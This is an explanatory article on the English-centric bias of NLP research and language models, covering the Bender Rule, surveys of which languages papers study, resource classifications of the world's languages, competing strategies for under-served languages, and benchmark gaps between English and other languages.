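# The English-centric bias of NLP and language models

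## The Bender Rule and why English went unnamed

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) build and study software that handles human language, such as translation programs, speech recognizers and chatbots. Much of this software now runs on language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict which words come next. The world has roughly 7,000 languages, but NLP researchers have developed and tested their methods mostly on English, and for many years they often did not say so. Critics say that results about English therefore pass for results about language in general, and that technology developed this way serves English speakers first.

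The imbalance begins with data. Unlabelled data is raw text or speech, and labelled data is text or speech that people have annotated with the right answers. For example, a recording of someone asking about the weather becomes labelled data when an annotator transcribes it or marks what the speaker wanted. Language models learn mainly from large amounts of unlabelled text, which is cheaper, but researchers still need labelled examples to measure how well a system works. A high-resource language has plenty of both kinds of data in digital form, while a low-resource language has little.

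*The #BenderRule*, a 2019 essay by Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, in the online magazine The Gradient, lists English, Mandarin Chinese, Arabic and French as high-resource languages, and possibly German, Portuguese, Spanish and Finnish. She called the list impressionistic. The LRE Map, a catalogue of language resources that grows as authors submit papers to participating conferences, shows the gaps between languages more reliably. In August 2019 it held 961 resources for English and another 121 for American English, compared with 216 for German, 180 for French and 103 for Mandarin. Only eleven languages had more than 50 resources.

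### From a workshop paper to a rule

In the late 2000s, machine learning was displacing systems that linguists had built from hand-written rules, and its advocates saw an advantage in needing little linguistic expertise. Some described any system without built-in linguistic knowledge as "language independent", reasoning that it could learn Swahili, for example, if given Swahili training data. Bender (2009), in *Linguistically Naïve != Language Independent*, objected that a lack of built-in linguistic knowledge does not make a system language independent.

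Bender's main example was the n-gram model, a simple language model that counts how often short runs of words occur and uses the counts to estimate which word is likely to come next. Nothing in the model refers to English grammar, but it works best for languages structured like English. Its counts are useful only if the same word forms recur often and words that depend on each other stand close together, and English meets both conditions. In a language where each word takes many forms, any one form is rare, so the model has few examples of it to count. Where word order is free, related words are often too far apart to appear in the same run.

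A second example involved developers who had tried to cover a range of languages. In 2007 Dasgupta and Ng published a program that splits words into roots and affixes, and they tested it on English, Bengali, Finnish and Turkish. It beat the best systems from a 2006 competition on Finnish and Turkish, but its F-score on those two languages was only about 66, against 79 on English. (The F-score runs to 100 and combines how many of the program's answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds.) Bender suspected that two assumptions in the program's design were responsible. The program looked for roots that also occur as words on their own, as English verbs often do and Finnish and Turkish verbs more rarely do. It also relied on suffixes keeping their spelling, but in Finnish and Turkish the vowels of many suffixes change to match the root. She granted that some languages are harder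 for some tasks. Programs that convert letters to sounds do worse on English than on German or Dutch, because English spelling is a poor guide to pronunciation. But she argued that developers should not assume such an explanation whenever a system falls short.

NLP researchers keep the ideas that raise the score on a test set. If the test set is in English, this process favors ideas that suit English, even if no one intends it. Bender called the result "overfitting" to the development language, by analogy with a model that has learned the quirks of its training data. A high score in English is therefore weak evidence of how well a method works in Finnish. If the researchers don't state that their data were in English, nothing prompts readers to ask whether the method works in other languages.

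Bender (2011), in *On Achieving and Evaluating Language-Independence in NLP*, turned the argument into a list of dos and don'ts. The first was to state the language under study, "even if it's English", because omitting it gives the work a "false veneer of language-independence". She had checked the papers from the 2009 meeting of the European chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society. Of the 45 papers that studied only English, 33 did not state this directly. She could identify the language in some of them from the datasets they cited, but in others only from the example sentences, or from the fact that the data came from undergraduates and the authors worked in the United States. Papers on translation and other bilingual tasks always named their languages.

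The message took years to catch on. In November 2018 Bender, frustrated that even people presenting new English datasets could fail to identify them as English, wrote on Twitter that "Natural Language" is *not* a synonym for "English". Between March and May 2019 Nathan Schneider, Yuval Pinter, Robert Munro and Andrew Caines independently began to speak of a "Bender Rule" or "Bender Clauses". They variously meant the practice of naming the language, a question that reviewers should put to authors, or a general skepticism about claims of language independence that rest on one language. The version that stuck was "Always name the language(s) you're working on". Presenters at that summer's conferences cited the rule on their posters. Bender suspected that an outside rule helped them go against custom, because colleagues thought it redundant, and so a little silly, to specify English. Linguists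 have since taken up the rule too. The blog post *The "Bender rule" in some linguistics journals in 2022* (2023) discusses the same habit of leaving English unstated in their field, where English is the unspoken norm and authors are more likely to name less commonly studied languages.

### What English makes easier

In the 2019 essay Bender listed properties of English that many other languages lack. Several of them save developers work, which the developers may not notice. English writers put spaces between words, so a program can find the words by splitting the text at the spaces. Developers working on Chinese, Japanese or Thai often have to work out where words begin and end first, and mistakes at this stage affect every later step. English words also change form very little. The verb *walk* has four forms, while a Finnish or Turkish verb has a great many, so each English form appears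 more often and a program can learn its behavior from less text. Bender acknowledged that newer neural networks, which work on sequences of characters, reduce the disadvantage for languages with many word forms but do not remove it.

Word order helps in a similar way. In "the dog bit the man", position alone shows who bit whom. A program that relies on position will do well in English but may fail in a language that marks these roles with word endings and has freer word order. Standard spelling matters more than developers tend to realize, because it lets every occurrence of a word count as the same word. Many languages have no settled spelling, and many have no written form. English also has the large quantity of text that some methods need. BERT, an influential language model that Google researchers published in 2019, learned from about 3.3 billion words and pieces of words. Most languages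 don't have enough text for such methods, however well they work in English.

Testing only on English can also hide methods that would help in other languages. In *Languages at ACL this year*, Robert Munro (2015) recalled that some methods in his doctoral research made a significant difference in more typical languages but none in English. A researcher who tested only on English would have discarded them. Munro added that most advances in the field were gains of two or three percent, and that most gains of that size were specific to one problem in one language.

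### How much of the research is on English

Bender's essay collected counts that she, Munro and Sabrina Mielke had made of the languages studied at ACL's annual meeting and its European conference (EACL).

| Conference | English | Next most common | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2004 | 87% | Chinese, 9% | Mielke |
| ACL 2008 | 63% | German and Chinese, 4% each | Bender |
| ACL 2008 | 87% | Chinese, 16% | Mielke |
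| EACL 2009 | 55% | German, 7% | Bender |
| ACL 2012 | 86% | Chinese, 23% | Mielke |
| ACL 2015 | 75% | Chinese, 5% | Munro |
| ACL 2016 | 90% | Chinese, 13% | Mielke |

The two rows for 2008 describe the same conference. Mielke counted papers and Bender counted studies, so a paper on English and three other languages was one English paper for Mielke but one English study out of four for Bender. Her 63% also leaves out work on pairs of languages, such as translation, and in 2008 all of those pairs included English. Munro had four crowdworkers read each of about 300 abstracts, and he divided a paper's count among the languages it named. In his post, he reports that 81% of the papers named no language and turned out to concern only English, which is hard to reconcile with the 75% that Bender's table takes from the same post.

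Bender warned that the numbers are not directly comparable, but Mielke's four numbers come from a single survey and show no decline in English between 2004 and 2016.

*Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to identify the languages in 7,906 papers from conferences and review cycles between 2023 and 2025. It classed 6,152 of the papers, or 78%, as studies of English and only 350 as studies of some other single language. It grouped multilingual papers separately, so the share of papers that involve English at all must be higher. Seven years after Bender's tweet, the study still had to assume English when an abstract named no language but mentioned a well-known English test.

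### The reviewing loop

Bender held that peer review keeps this pattern in place. Reviewers regard work on Bengali, for example, as "language specific" and therefore less important than equivalent work on English. They also tend to mistake the best English result on a task for the best result overall, and when authors do not compare their system with it, reviewers cannot tell whether the paper is any good. This gives researchers who want to publish a reason to choose English, which adds to the English datasets and results that reviewers will use to judge later papers. The cycle depends on the belief that work on English is not itself language specific, and Bender thought that leaving English unnamed protected that belief.

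In 2019 this was mostly an insider's observation. Barkhordar and colleagues have since tested part of it on 15,645 reviews. They defined a comment as biased if the reviewer judged a paper by its choice of language rather than by the scope its authors had claimed. For example, asking for English experiments is fair if the authors claim that their method works across languages, but unfair if they set out to study Korean word structure. Experienced researchers labelled 529 passages by hand, and the team then applied the language model that best matched their labels to the whole collection. It found biased comments in 14.8% of reviews of papers on a single language other than English, and in 0.4% of reviews of papers on English. Some biased comments gave unearned praise for working on a neglected language, but negative comments outnumbered positive ones by more than two to one. The most common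 complaint was that the authors had not shown that their method generalizes to other languages, even though they had never claimed that it did.

These figures support Bender's description of how reviewers think, with some limits. About 85% of the reviews of non-English papers contained no such comment. The reviews came mostly from accepted papers, so the study cannot show how often biased reviews lead to rejection. If they often do, the true rate of bias is higher than the measured one. Multilingual papers that named their languages, as the Bender Rule asks, also had a higher rate of biased reviews (4.2%) than those that wrote only "multilingual" or gave a number of languages (0.3%). Part of this difference may come from the detector, which used only titles, abstracts and reviews, but following the rule may also give reviewers something to object to.

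### Whether authors follow the rule

Ducel, Fort and colleagues (2022), in *Do we Name the Languages we Study?*, made the first systematic attempt to measure compliance with the rule. They collected 13,931 articles from ACL (1979 to 2020) and the Language Resources and Evaluation Conference (LREC, 2000 to 2020). One of the team read a random sample of 970 and sorted them into four groups. The first contained articles with the language named somewhere, even once on the last page. The second contained articles where the language was not named, but a reader could deduce it from a dataset listed in the LRE Map. In the third group, a reader could not deduce the language, and in the fourth, the rule did not apply, as with purely theoretical work.

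About 90% of the LREC articles named the language, against 55% of the ACL articles. The rule did not apply to another 13% of the ACL articles. The remaining 32% should have named a language but did not, compared with 8% of the LREC articles. LREC is a conference about language resources, so its authors have more reason than most to specify which language they are working on.

To cover the remaining articles, Ducel and colleagues built two classifiers. One searched for any of some 500 language names. The other, which did better on ACL articles, was trained to distinguish sentences about the language under study from passing mentions of other languages. It estimated that 59% of ACL articles name the language they study, which is close to the hand count. The share stayed mostly between 50% and 60% from year to year, with a rise in 2020 that may or may not reflect Bender's essay. English was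 the only unnamed language they found in the articles that broke the rule.

Their data stop a year after the rule got its name, and they asked for someone to repeat the count later. Nobody seems to have done so, and Gagnier and Kirubakaran (2026), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation of Automated Language of Study Extraction*, still cite the 2022 figures for how often authors comply. Their study also suggests that the count is hard, since two people who independently listed the languages studied in 431 papers produced identical lists for only 73% of the papers.

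There is some indirect evidence of change. Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Us?*, used language models to analyze the limitations sections of 16,067 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at ACL and EMNLP, another leading conference. Between 2020 and 2022, authors became much more likely to list language coverage as a limitation. The team thinks Bender's call is a likely part of the reason, and the timing is consistent with that. But fewer than one paper in ten had a limitations section until late 2022, when the conferences began to require one, so the early figures cover only the few papers that included one voluntarily, while the later figures cover nearly all papers. The team also warns against reading causes into its trends.

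### Whether naming the language is enough

Bender conceded that the rule seems obvious, and naming English changes nothing in the experiment, but she denied that readers can always tell which language a paper studies. Researchers speak of "the Penn Treebank", a standard collection of parsed sentences, when they mean the English one, although there are Penn treebanks for Chinese and Arabic as well. Leaving out the language also makes the field harder to survey. *Shoulders of Giants* (2024), a study of how openly NLP researchers share their data and code, searched abstracts for language names and so missed papers whose abstracts had none. The team urged colleagues to follow the Bender Rule for that reason.

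A stronger form of the objection is that authors can name English and still study nothing else. The counts give this some support, since English still dominated the papers of 2023 to 2025. Bender called naming the language "really the bare minimum", necessary for broadening the field but not enough to do it. Her 2011 list went much further, asking authors to state which languages a method is meant to cover and to test it on several that are not closely related. It also asked reviewers to stop demanding results on the same languages for the sake of comparison.

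A language's name can also be too broad. Most authors who write "Chinese" do not specify which Chinese language they mean, though it is usually Mandarin, and a system that learned from one group of English speakers may work badly for another. Bender and Batya Friedman therefore proposed in 2018 that every NLP system come with a data statement, a document that records which varieties of a language the data contain, why the developers chose those data, and who the speakers and annotators were. Bender wrote that this would give people a chance to address the prejudices a model picks up from its text, though it would not remove them.

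A small part of this idea has entered the checklist that authors fill in for ACL's conferences, where one item is about documenting what their data cover, including languages and demographic groups. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) examined the 73,922 checklist answers for papers accepted at EMNLP 2025. They judged 45% of the explanations for a "no" to be poor, often because they were very short or empty, and found that 6% of the checklists contained contradictory answers. These figures are for the whole checklist, not the item on languages specifically, but they give little reason to think that a compulsory box makes authors reconsider their choice of English.

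## How unevenly languages are resourced, and three views of what to do

Joshi, Santy and colleagues at Microsoft Research India counted the data available in each language for their 2020 paper, *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. Researchers still use the count. For labelled data, the team counted each language's datasets in the catalogues of the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), an American distributor of language data, and the European Language Resources Association (ELRA). For unlabelled text, they used the number of Wikipedia pages as a proxy. Dutch, with about 29 million native speakers, had 69 catalogued items and 2 million Wikipedia articles. Somali, with 18 million, had 2 items and 5,500 articles.

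The team counted datasets rather than examples because tasks differ in how much data they need. A competitive translation system needed millions of examples at the time, while a question-answering system needed around 100,000. The drawback is that a small dataset counts as much as a huge one. The team used these two measures to sort 2,485 languages into six classes, from "The Left-Behinds" (class 0) to "The Winners" (class 5).

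| Class | Data | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none of either kind | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Bora | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Some raw text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Fijian, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Some raw text, a few labelled datasets | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Much raw text, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Cebuano, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
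| 4 | Nearly as much raw text as class 5, less labelled data | Russian, Vietnamese, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Plenty of both | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

### Counting languages or counting speakers

Classes 3 to 5 contain only 53 languages, about 2% of those in the table, but their speakers number 5.2 billion out of 7.5 billion, or about 69%. The size of the exclusion therefore depends on whether one counts languages or people, and on which classes one treats as excluded. Bengali is in class 3, yet *Structural Silence* (Roy and Roy, 2026) describes it as badly underserved, with roughly 285 million speakers and less than 0.5% of web content. Without class 3, the share of speakers falls to 55%.

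Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, combined both ways of counting in one formula. They scored a technology in each language from 0 to 1 by dividing its performance by the best possible performance. They then averaged these scores, weighting each language by n^τ / Σ n^τ, where n is its number of speakers. Setting τ to 1 gives each person equal weight, setting it to 0 gives each language equal weight, and values in between mix the two. Suppose 90 people speak a language with perfect technology and 10 people speak a language with none. The average is 0.9 if τ is 1, 0.5 if τ is 0, and 0.75 if τ is one half.

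The choice of τ also changes which languages get priority. Weighting languages by number of speakers favors Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which already have fairly good technology. Weighting all languages equally favors small ones such as Warlpiri and North Sami. A mixture of the two favors languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba, which have many speakers but poor technology. In practice, the economic output of a language's speakers predicted the number of papers about it better than the number of speakers did.

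### Which languages and structures the field has covered

Joshi and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely a conference's papers were spread across languages. They worked out the share of papers that mentioned each language, scaled the shares to add up to 1, and calculated S = −Σ p ln p, where p is a language's scaled share. S is 0.33 if 90% of mentions go to one language and 10% to another, and 2.30 if ten languages get 10% each. Entropy rose markedly in the 2010s at ACL, EMNLP, LREC and NAACL, ACL's North American conference. The team thought growing interest in cross-lingual methods might be the reason.

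The measure counts a passing mention as much as a full study. Papers that study English without naming it add nothing to the count for English, which makes a conference look more diverse than it is. Entropy also ignores how much the languages differ, so ten closely related European languages score the same 2.30 as ten unrelated ones. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) points out that diversity includes the differences between languages as well as their number.

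Joshi and colleagues examined those differences separately, using a database that records 192 structural features, such as word order, for 2,679 languages. Each feature has several categories, and 549 of the 1,139 categories occur only in languages of classes 0 to 2. Systems built for the better-resourced languages will never have had to handle them. Part of this result is unsurprising, since any 53 languages would lack many of the rarer categories found among 2,400 others.

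The team illustrated the possible effect with two Semitic languages, Amharic, which has nine of the neglected categories, and Arabic, which has none. In a 2019 test, a multilingual system had to match English sentences with their translations. Its error rate was 60.71% for Amharic and 7.8% for Arabic. Unfamiliar structure may have contributed, but Amharic also had far less data. Among the other languages compared, having more neglected categories did not always mean a higher error rate. Breton had seven and an error rate of 83.5%, while Kabyle had eight and an error rate of 39.1%.

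### How far to trust the classes

Joshi and colleagues wrote that class 3 languages have a "thriving cultural community" online. One of their examples is Cebuano, spoken mostly in the southern Philippines. Its Wikipedia has more than 6 million articles, second only to English. But a program by the Swedish linguist Sverker Johansson generated most of them, as Phiddian reported in *Wikipedia's largest non-English version was created by a bot* (2025). The program filled a few hundred sentence templates with facts from databases, mainly about plants, animals and places. Johansson chose Cebuano because it is his wife's native language, and she helped write the templates. Filipino editors found grammatical and factual errors in many pages but had too few volunteers to fix them. Readers in the Philippines view the Cebuano edition tens of thousands of times a month and the English edition more than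 100 million times.

Labelled data can hardly explain Cebuano's place in class 3. Tan and Duan (2026), in *Beyond Catalogue Counts*, found three Cebuano datasets in the LDC catalogue and none in the LRE Map. They found four for Swahili, which Joshi and colleagues had put in class 2. Cebuano also does not seem to have an unusual amount of text outside Wikipedia. *Goldfish* (2024), a set of small models each trained on one language, had about as much text for Cebuano as for Lao, another class 2 language. Joshi and colleagues did not explain individual placements, but Cebuano is very probably in class 3 because of Wikipedia articles written by software.

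Cebuano is an extreme case of a wider problem. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) audited 889 Wikipedia articles for signs that a bot or translation tool had produced them, and flagged 41.5% of the Swahili articles and 15% of the Hindi ones, but no more than 7% in most European languages. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) proposes measuring raw text by Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, instead of Wikipedia.

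The catalogues, by contrast, omit some data that exist. Tan and Duan found that 118 of the 200 most widely spoken languages had no dataset in either the LDC catalogue or the LRE Map, and another 23 had almost none. They then searched research papers for datasets in these 141 languages, using a language model to find candidates and people to check them. They found 609 datasets in 53 languages, including 30 for Nepali and 26 for Setswana, neither of which had a catalogue entry. Only 356 could still be downloaded freely. The search found nothing for the other 88 languages, though it will have missed some datasets because it covered mostly papers in English.

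Despite these problems, researchers were still using the 2020 classes in 2026. *MLAIRE* (2026), a test of multilingual search, groups classes 0 to 2 as low-resource, class 3 as mid-resource and classes 4 and 5 as high-resource. *OpenBibleTTS* (2026), a collection of speech data, lists the class of each of its languages but leaves the entry blank for those the 2020 taxonomy omitted.

*The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) describes the scale of digital support used by Ethnologue, a reference catalogue of the world's languages. The scale runs from "Still" (no sign of digital support) to "Thriving" (virtual assistants as well as simpler tools). Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, compared 7,613 languages' strength in daily life with their presence online. They called 27% of them "Invisible Giants", strong offline but nearly absent online, and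 wrote that these languages have millions of speakers. Their method does not support that description, because they split the languages at the median, and a language can be stronger than half of the world's languages and still have few speakers.

More recent counts of data show much the same imbalance as the 2020 count. According to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), English makes up 57.4% of the volume of datasets on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, while Chinese makes up 1.0%. English has 18.5% of the world's speakers and Chinese has 14.3%.

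### Building for each language

One view is that people should build data, tests and tools for each neglected language. Joshi and colleagues argued that the newest methods could make things worse for class 0, because models that learn from raw text cannot learn a language that has virtually none. Someone has to record its speakers and transcribe what they say. Even when a general model works in a language, nobody can know that without a test in that language.

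Those who hold this view also see the shortage as the result of choices. Roy and Roy blame Bengali's lack of resources on decades of decisions about funding and design, since the language has a long literary history and more speakers than most. Deliberate effort has worked before. Blasi and colleagues found large gains over seven years in software that produces the forms of a word, and credited the gains to UniMorph, a project to cover as many languages as possible.

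The most ambitious plan of this kind dates from September 2026, when 60 organizations signed a joint commitment (Gibson, *Five-year goal to help 3bn people use AI in their own language*, 2026). The signatories include Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, the World Bank and Masakhane, a community of African NLP researchers. Within five years, they aim to make AI tools usable, in speech as well as text, for an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages current models under-represent. In *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, published by the Gates Foundation, they promise open data, tests that track progress, working tools, and safeguards for privacy and consent. They hold that "the barrier is no longer the technology" but the lack of a decision to act.

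Because the goal is measured by how many people are served, the signatories could come close to it by serving the larger neglected languages and leaving out thousands of small ones. They also do not define how well a tool must work before its users count towards the total.

Joshi and colleagues made a more modest proposal for researchers, which was to add questions to submission and review forms about whether a method applies to a range of languages and whether the work helps to include more of them. They were wary of separate conference tracks for low-resource languages, which might marginalize those languages further. But the first question can backfire, because it invites the complaint that Barkhordar and colleagues found most often in biased reviews. A form with that question would need to make clear that a study of one language is legitimate, whichever language it is.

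### Relying on transfer

A second view is that most of the improvement will come from better general models through cross-lingual transfer, in which an ability learned mainly from data in one language carries over to another. In the version Joshi and colleagues described, a single model first learns from raw text in many languages. Because it uses the same parameters for all of them, it can come to represent sentences with the same meaning in similar ways. Developers then train it on labelled examples in English, such as questions with their answers. If the model's representations of Swahili questions resemble those of English ones, it can answer in Swahili without having seen a labelled Swahili example. The test on Amharic and Arabic measured that resemblance, because the system matched sentences by how similar their representations were.

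The best argument for this view is the number of datasets the alternative would require. Blasi and colleagues studied six tasks, and making one dataset per task for each of the 2,485 languages in the 2020 table would take almost 15,000 datasets. In 2021 the standard tests for question answering covered 17 languages. By contrast, improving a general model can help many languages at once, including those whose speakers have no money for their own project. Joshi and colleagues shared some of this hope. They thought transfer could remove the need for large labelled datasets in every language, and that it had already helped class 3 languages.

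Transfer has drawbacks even between closely related languages. *FilBench* (2025), a test of language models on Philippine languages, found that models often confused Cebuano with Filipino, the national language, which is based on Tagalog. For example, *aso* means "smoke" in Cebuano but "dog" in Tagalog, and models mistakenly wrote about dogs. The researchers suspect that abilities carry over more easily because the two languages are similar, but that the similarity also makes them harder to tell apart, especially since the models were trained on so little Cebuano. This fits the idea of shared representations, though the researchers did not check for them inside the models.

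Roy and Roy cite a 2024 finding that XGLM and BLOOM, two large multilingual models, could be worse at predicting text in languages with little text available than a model that looks only at the previous word. Including a language in a model's training therefore does not guarantee competence in it. Both models are now old, however, so the finding is weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

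### Leaving the choice to communities

Both views assume that the speakers of every language want the same technology. Steven Bird, a linguist at Charles Darwin University in Australia, disputes this in *Must NLP be Extractive?* (2024). He distinguishes about 500 institutional languages from some 6,500 oral vernaculars, whose speakers use a "contact language" to deal with the outside world. He argues that speech recognition and machine translation should target the contact languages, and that researchers should approach the vernaculars differently. He describes an Indigenous community that reshaped a plan to extract data from it into one built on relationships, and calls the resulting approach "relational NLP".

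If Bird is right, the number of languages in class 0 (2,191) is a poor measure of unmet need, since many of their speakers already use another language for the purposes the technology serves. Describing languages as winners or left behind, as if in a race, also assumes a goal that their communities did not choose. *It's how you do things that matters* (2024), a study of language technology for Indigenous communities, draws on Bird's earlier work to argue that this assumption takes power away from them.

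In a footnote to her 2019 essay in The Gradient, Bender noted that being "left out" of language technology may sometimes be an advantage, because marginalized groups are more likely to suffer from surveillance built on it. Khanna and Li object to institutions in rich countries collecting a community's data, building products from the data and selling these back to the community. They want communities to govern the datasets and share in the income.

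In July 2026, the Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI), which campaigns for a multilingual internet, tried to turn such principles into a procedure. CODI's *A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI* introduces a report by experts in AI, linguistics and Indigenous data governance. Communities can use its framework to assess how well AI systems represent their language, choose a goal, and work out what data they need. The goal might be only to make the language searchable online. The framework also covers ownership and consent, and includes a warning that "translation is not representation", because a system can translate a language without representing the knowledge and culture of its speakers.

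The case against Bird's division is that a language without technology may lose speakers, a point Bender also makes. Even a keyboard or a spell checker adds to a language's value, which can affect how its speakers do at school and whether they keep using the language. Joshi and colleagues feared that speakers of class 0 languages would drift to class 5 languages for lack of tools. A community that declines a tool today may therefore also be deciding whether its grandchildren speak the language.

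It can also be hard to say who speaks for a community. When someone proposed deleting Cebuano Wikipedia in 2018, the official Philippine Wikimedia community strongly opposed the idea, and a few local editors worked with Johansson to improve the site, although it looks at first like something an outsider imposed on the language.

### Where the views part

The three camps overlap. CODI signed the joint commitment, as did several companies that build general models, and Joshi and colleagues wanted both more data and better transfer. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether transfer works for languages with little text. If it does, a community may need only a good test and a small amount of data, and large collection projects will look wasteful. If it works only for languages that have plenty of text or a close relative that does, most of class 0 will get nothing unless someone builds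 systems for those languages.

Another open question is whether safety training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests and avoid harmful answers, transfers between languages along with ability. The second view depends on both transferring. A model could learn through transfer to understand a harmful request in Zulu without learning to refuse it, in which case better transfer would expose Zulu speakers to new risks.

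Test results cannot settle who decides how a language's data is used. The joint commitment includes promises to provide data under open licenses and to respect data sovereignty, a community's control over its own data. These promises can conflict, because an open license generally lets anyone use the data, including for surveillance, and a community cannot easily withdraw recordings that others have copied. A small community can discuss this before it agrees, but the 285 million speakers of Bengali have no comparable way to give or refuse consent. The third view therefore offers much clearer guidance for Warlpiri than for Bengali.

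## Whether the gap in quality and cost is closing

Language models learn mostly from web text, and English's share of that text is far larger than its share of the world's speakers. English accounts for nearly half of all URLs, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026). The World Bank warns that models will be less useful in languages with many speakers but few pages, most of which are spoken in low- and middle-income countries. URL counts are only a rough guide to training data, since pages differ in length and developers choose which ones to train on. Until recently, models performed far worse in Yoruba, which has tens of millions of speakers in West Africa and little text online, than in English. That gap would persist if models could learn a language only from text in that language.

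### Exam scores relative to English

Anthropic's developer page *Multilingual support* lists Claude models' scores in 14 languages besides English, each as a percentage of the same model's score in English. The scores are from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), an exam of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including mathematics, computer science and law. An older version of the page, online in October 2025, gave scores for earlier models.

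| Language | Haiku 3.5 (older page) | Best Claude 4 model (older page) | Haiku 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 94.6% | 98.0% | 98.1% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Hindi | 80.1% | 96.7% | 96.6% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Bengali | 72.9% | 95.2% | 95.4% | 98.6% | 99.2% |
| Swahili | 64.7% | 89.5% | 94.0% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Yoruba | 46.1% | 78.9% | 87.0% | 96.3% | 98.5% |

The scores on the two pages do not form a single series because the test changed. The older scores come from a version of MMLU translated by professionals for OpenAI. The newer ones come from Global-MMLU, a version in 42 languages described in *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024). It reuses OpenAI's translation for Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba, so the questions in those languages are probably much the same. Anthropic also ran the newer models at their highest reasoning effort and left out questions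 that safety filters blocked or that went unanswered. The omissions never exceed 1.7% of the questions, too few to explain a rise in Yoruba from 78.9% to 98.5%, though the extra reasoning may explain some of it.

Relative scores can mislead at both ends of the scale. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses every answer gets about 25% right. If a model scores 80% in English, guessing in another language would still give it a relative score of 31%. At that English level, Haiku 3.5's relative score of 46.1% in Yoruba would put it only about a fifth of the way from guessing to its English score. Near the top, relative scores make the remaining gap look smaller than it is. For a model that answers 90% of the English questions correctly, a relative score of 98.5% means about 14% more wrong answers than in English, 96.3% means a third more, and 87.0% means more than twice as many.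 Haiku is the small, cheap model in each generation, so the people who can least afford the best model may also face the widest gap.

### A broader test in African languages

*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023) combines 22 datasets into a test of 15 tasks in 64 African languages. In some tasks, the model sorts texts, for example by topic or by what a user wants (such as freezing a bank account or playing music). Others involve school mathematics, exam questions, translation, news summaries, or restoring missing tone marks and accents. The comparison with English covers seven of the tasks and 14 African languages. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did best.

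| GPT-4o's task | English | Average of 14 African languages | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a text | 89.2 | 83.0 | 93% |
| What a user wants | 86.2 | 78.4 | 91% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 89.2 | 66.3 | 74% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 88.0 | 63.1 | 72% |
| School mathematics | 88.8 | 57.3 | 65% |
| All seven tasks | 85.1 | 66.0 | 78% |

GPT-4o usually identified a text's topic correctly, but it did much worse on tasks that required reasoning or recalling facts. The gap with English was even wider for open models, whose weights anyone can download. The best of them, Gemma 2 27B, averaged 80.6 in English and 43.5 in the African languages.

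These results roughly match Claude's scores from the same period, when Claude Sonnet 3.5 reached 83.9% in Swahili and 64.9% in Yoruba. Claude's scores have since risen so much that a relative score of 72% on exam questions is a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

AfroBench also found that scores rose with the amount of web text in a language, which may help explain the gap. Swahili, with more than 2.4 gigabytes, had the best scores of the 14 languages, and Wolof, with about 5 megabytes, had the worst. On tasks with labelled training examples, smaller models trained on them beat the best general model by about 11.5 points on average. That was good evidence for building datasets in each language, at least with the general models of 2024.

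Ojo and colleagues warn that developers disclose little about their training data, so nobody can tell how many of the test questions it includes. The same doubt applies to the Claude scores, because MMLU has been public since 2020. This could distort a relative score in either direction. A model that had memorized only the English questions would look worse in Yoruba by comparison, while one that had also been trained on the published translations would look better.

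### What translated exams miss

MMLU was originally written in English, and much of it is about the United States. Singh and colleagues asked 200 annotators to examine 2,850 of its questions, 50 from each subject, with at least three people judging each question. The annotators found that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions they tagged with a single culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture and 1.1% African culture. Nearly three quarters of the Western questions required knowledge of the United States. One set of ethics questions refers to "moral standards in the US". A model can therefore do very well on the Yoruba version without knowing anything about Nigerian law or history, which a Yoruba speaker is more likely to ask about.

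These questions can also change which model looks best. When the team ranked 14 models on the culturally specific questions alone, an average of 5.7 models per language changed places from the ranking on all annotated questions, compared with 3.4 when it used only the remaining questions.

A low score in some languages may also reflect badly translated questions rather than a weak model. In 16 of the 42 languages, including Hausa, Igbo and Somali, Global-MMLU consists entirely of Google Translate's output. In another 11, including Amharic, community members corrected a few hundred questions per language on average and left the rest uncorrected. Anthropic's table avoids most of this problem by including only languages with professional translations or corrections, but that leaves out many of the languages where the gap is likely to be largest.

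A multiple-choice exam also does not require a model to write in the language. A model could understand the question and choose the right option but still write bad Yoruba. TrainAI's *Frontier AI models score worse than a coin flip on grammar* (2026) announces a test of 30 languages in which leading models reportedly did worse than chance in some of them, though it is a vendor's press release and deserves some caution. AfroBench offers weak support for the same idea. GPT-4o scored 35.1 when translating into African languages and 40.7 when translating out of them, on a 100-point scale that measures overlap with a human translation, but scores for output in different languages are not strictly comparable.

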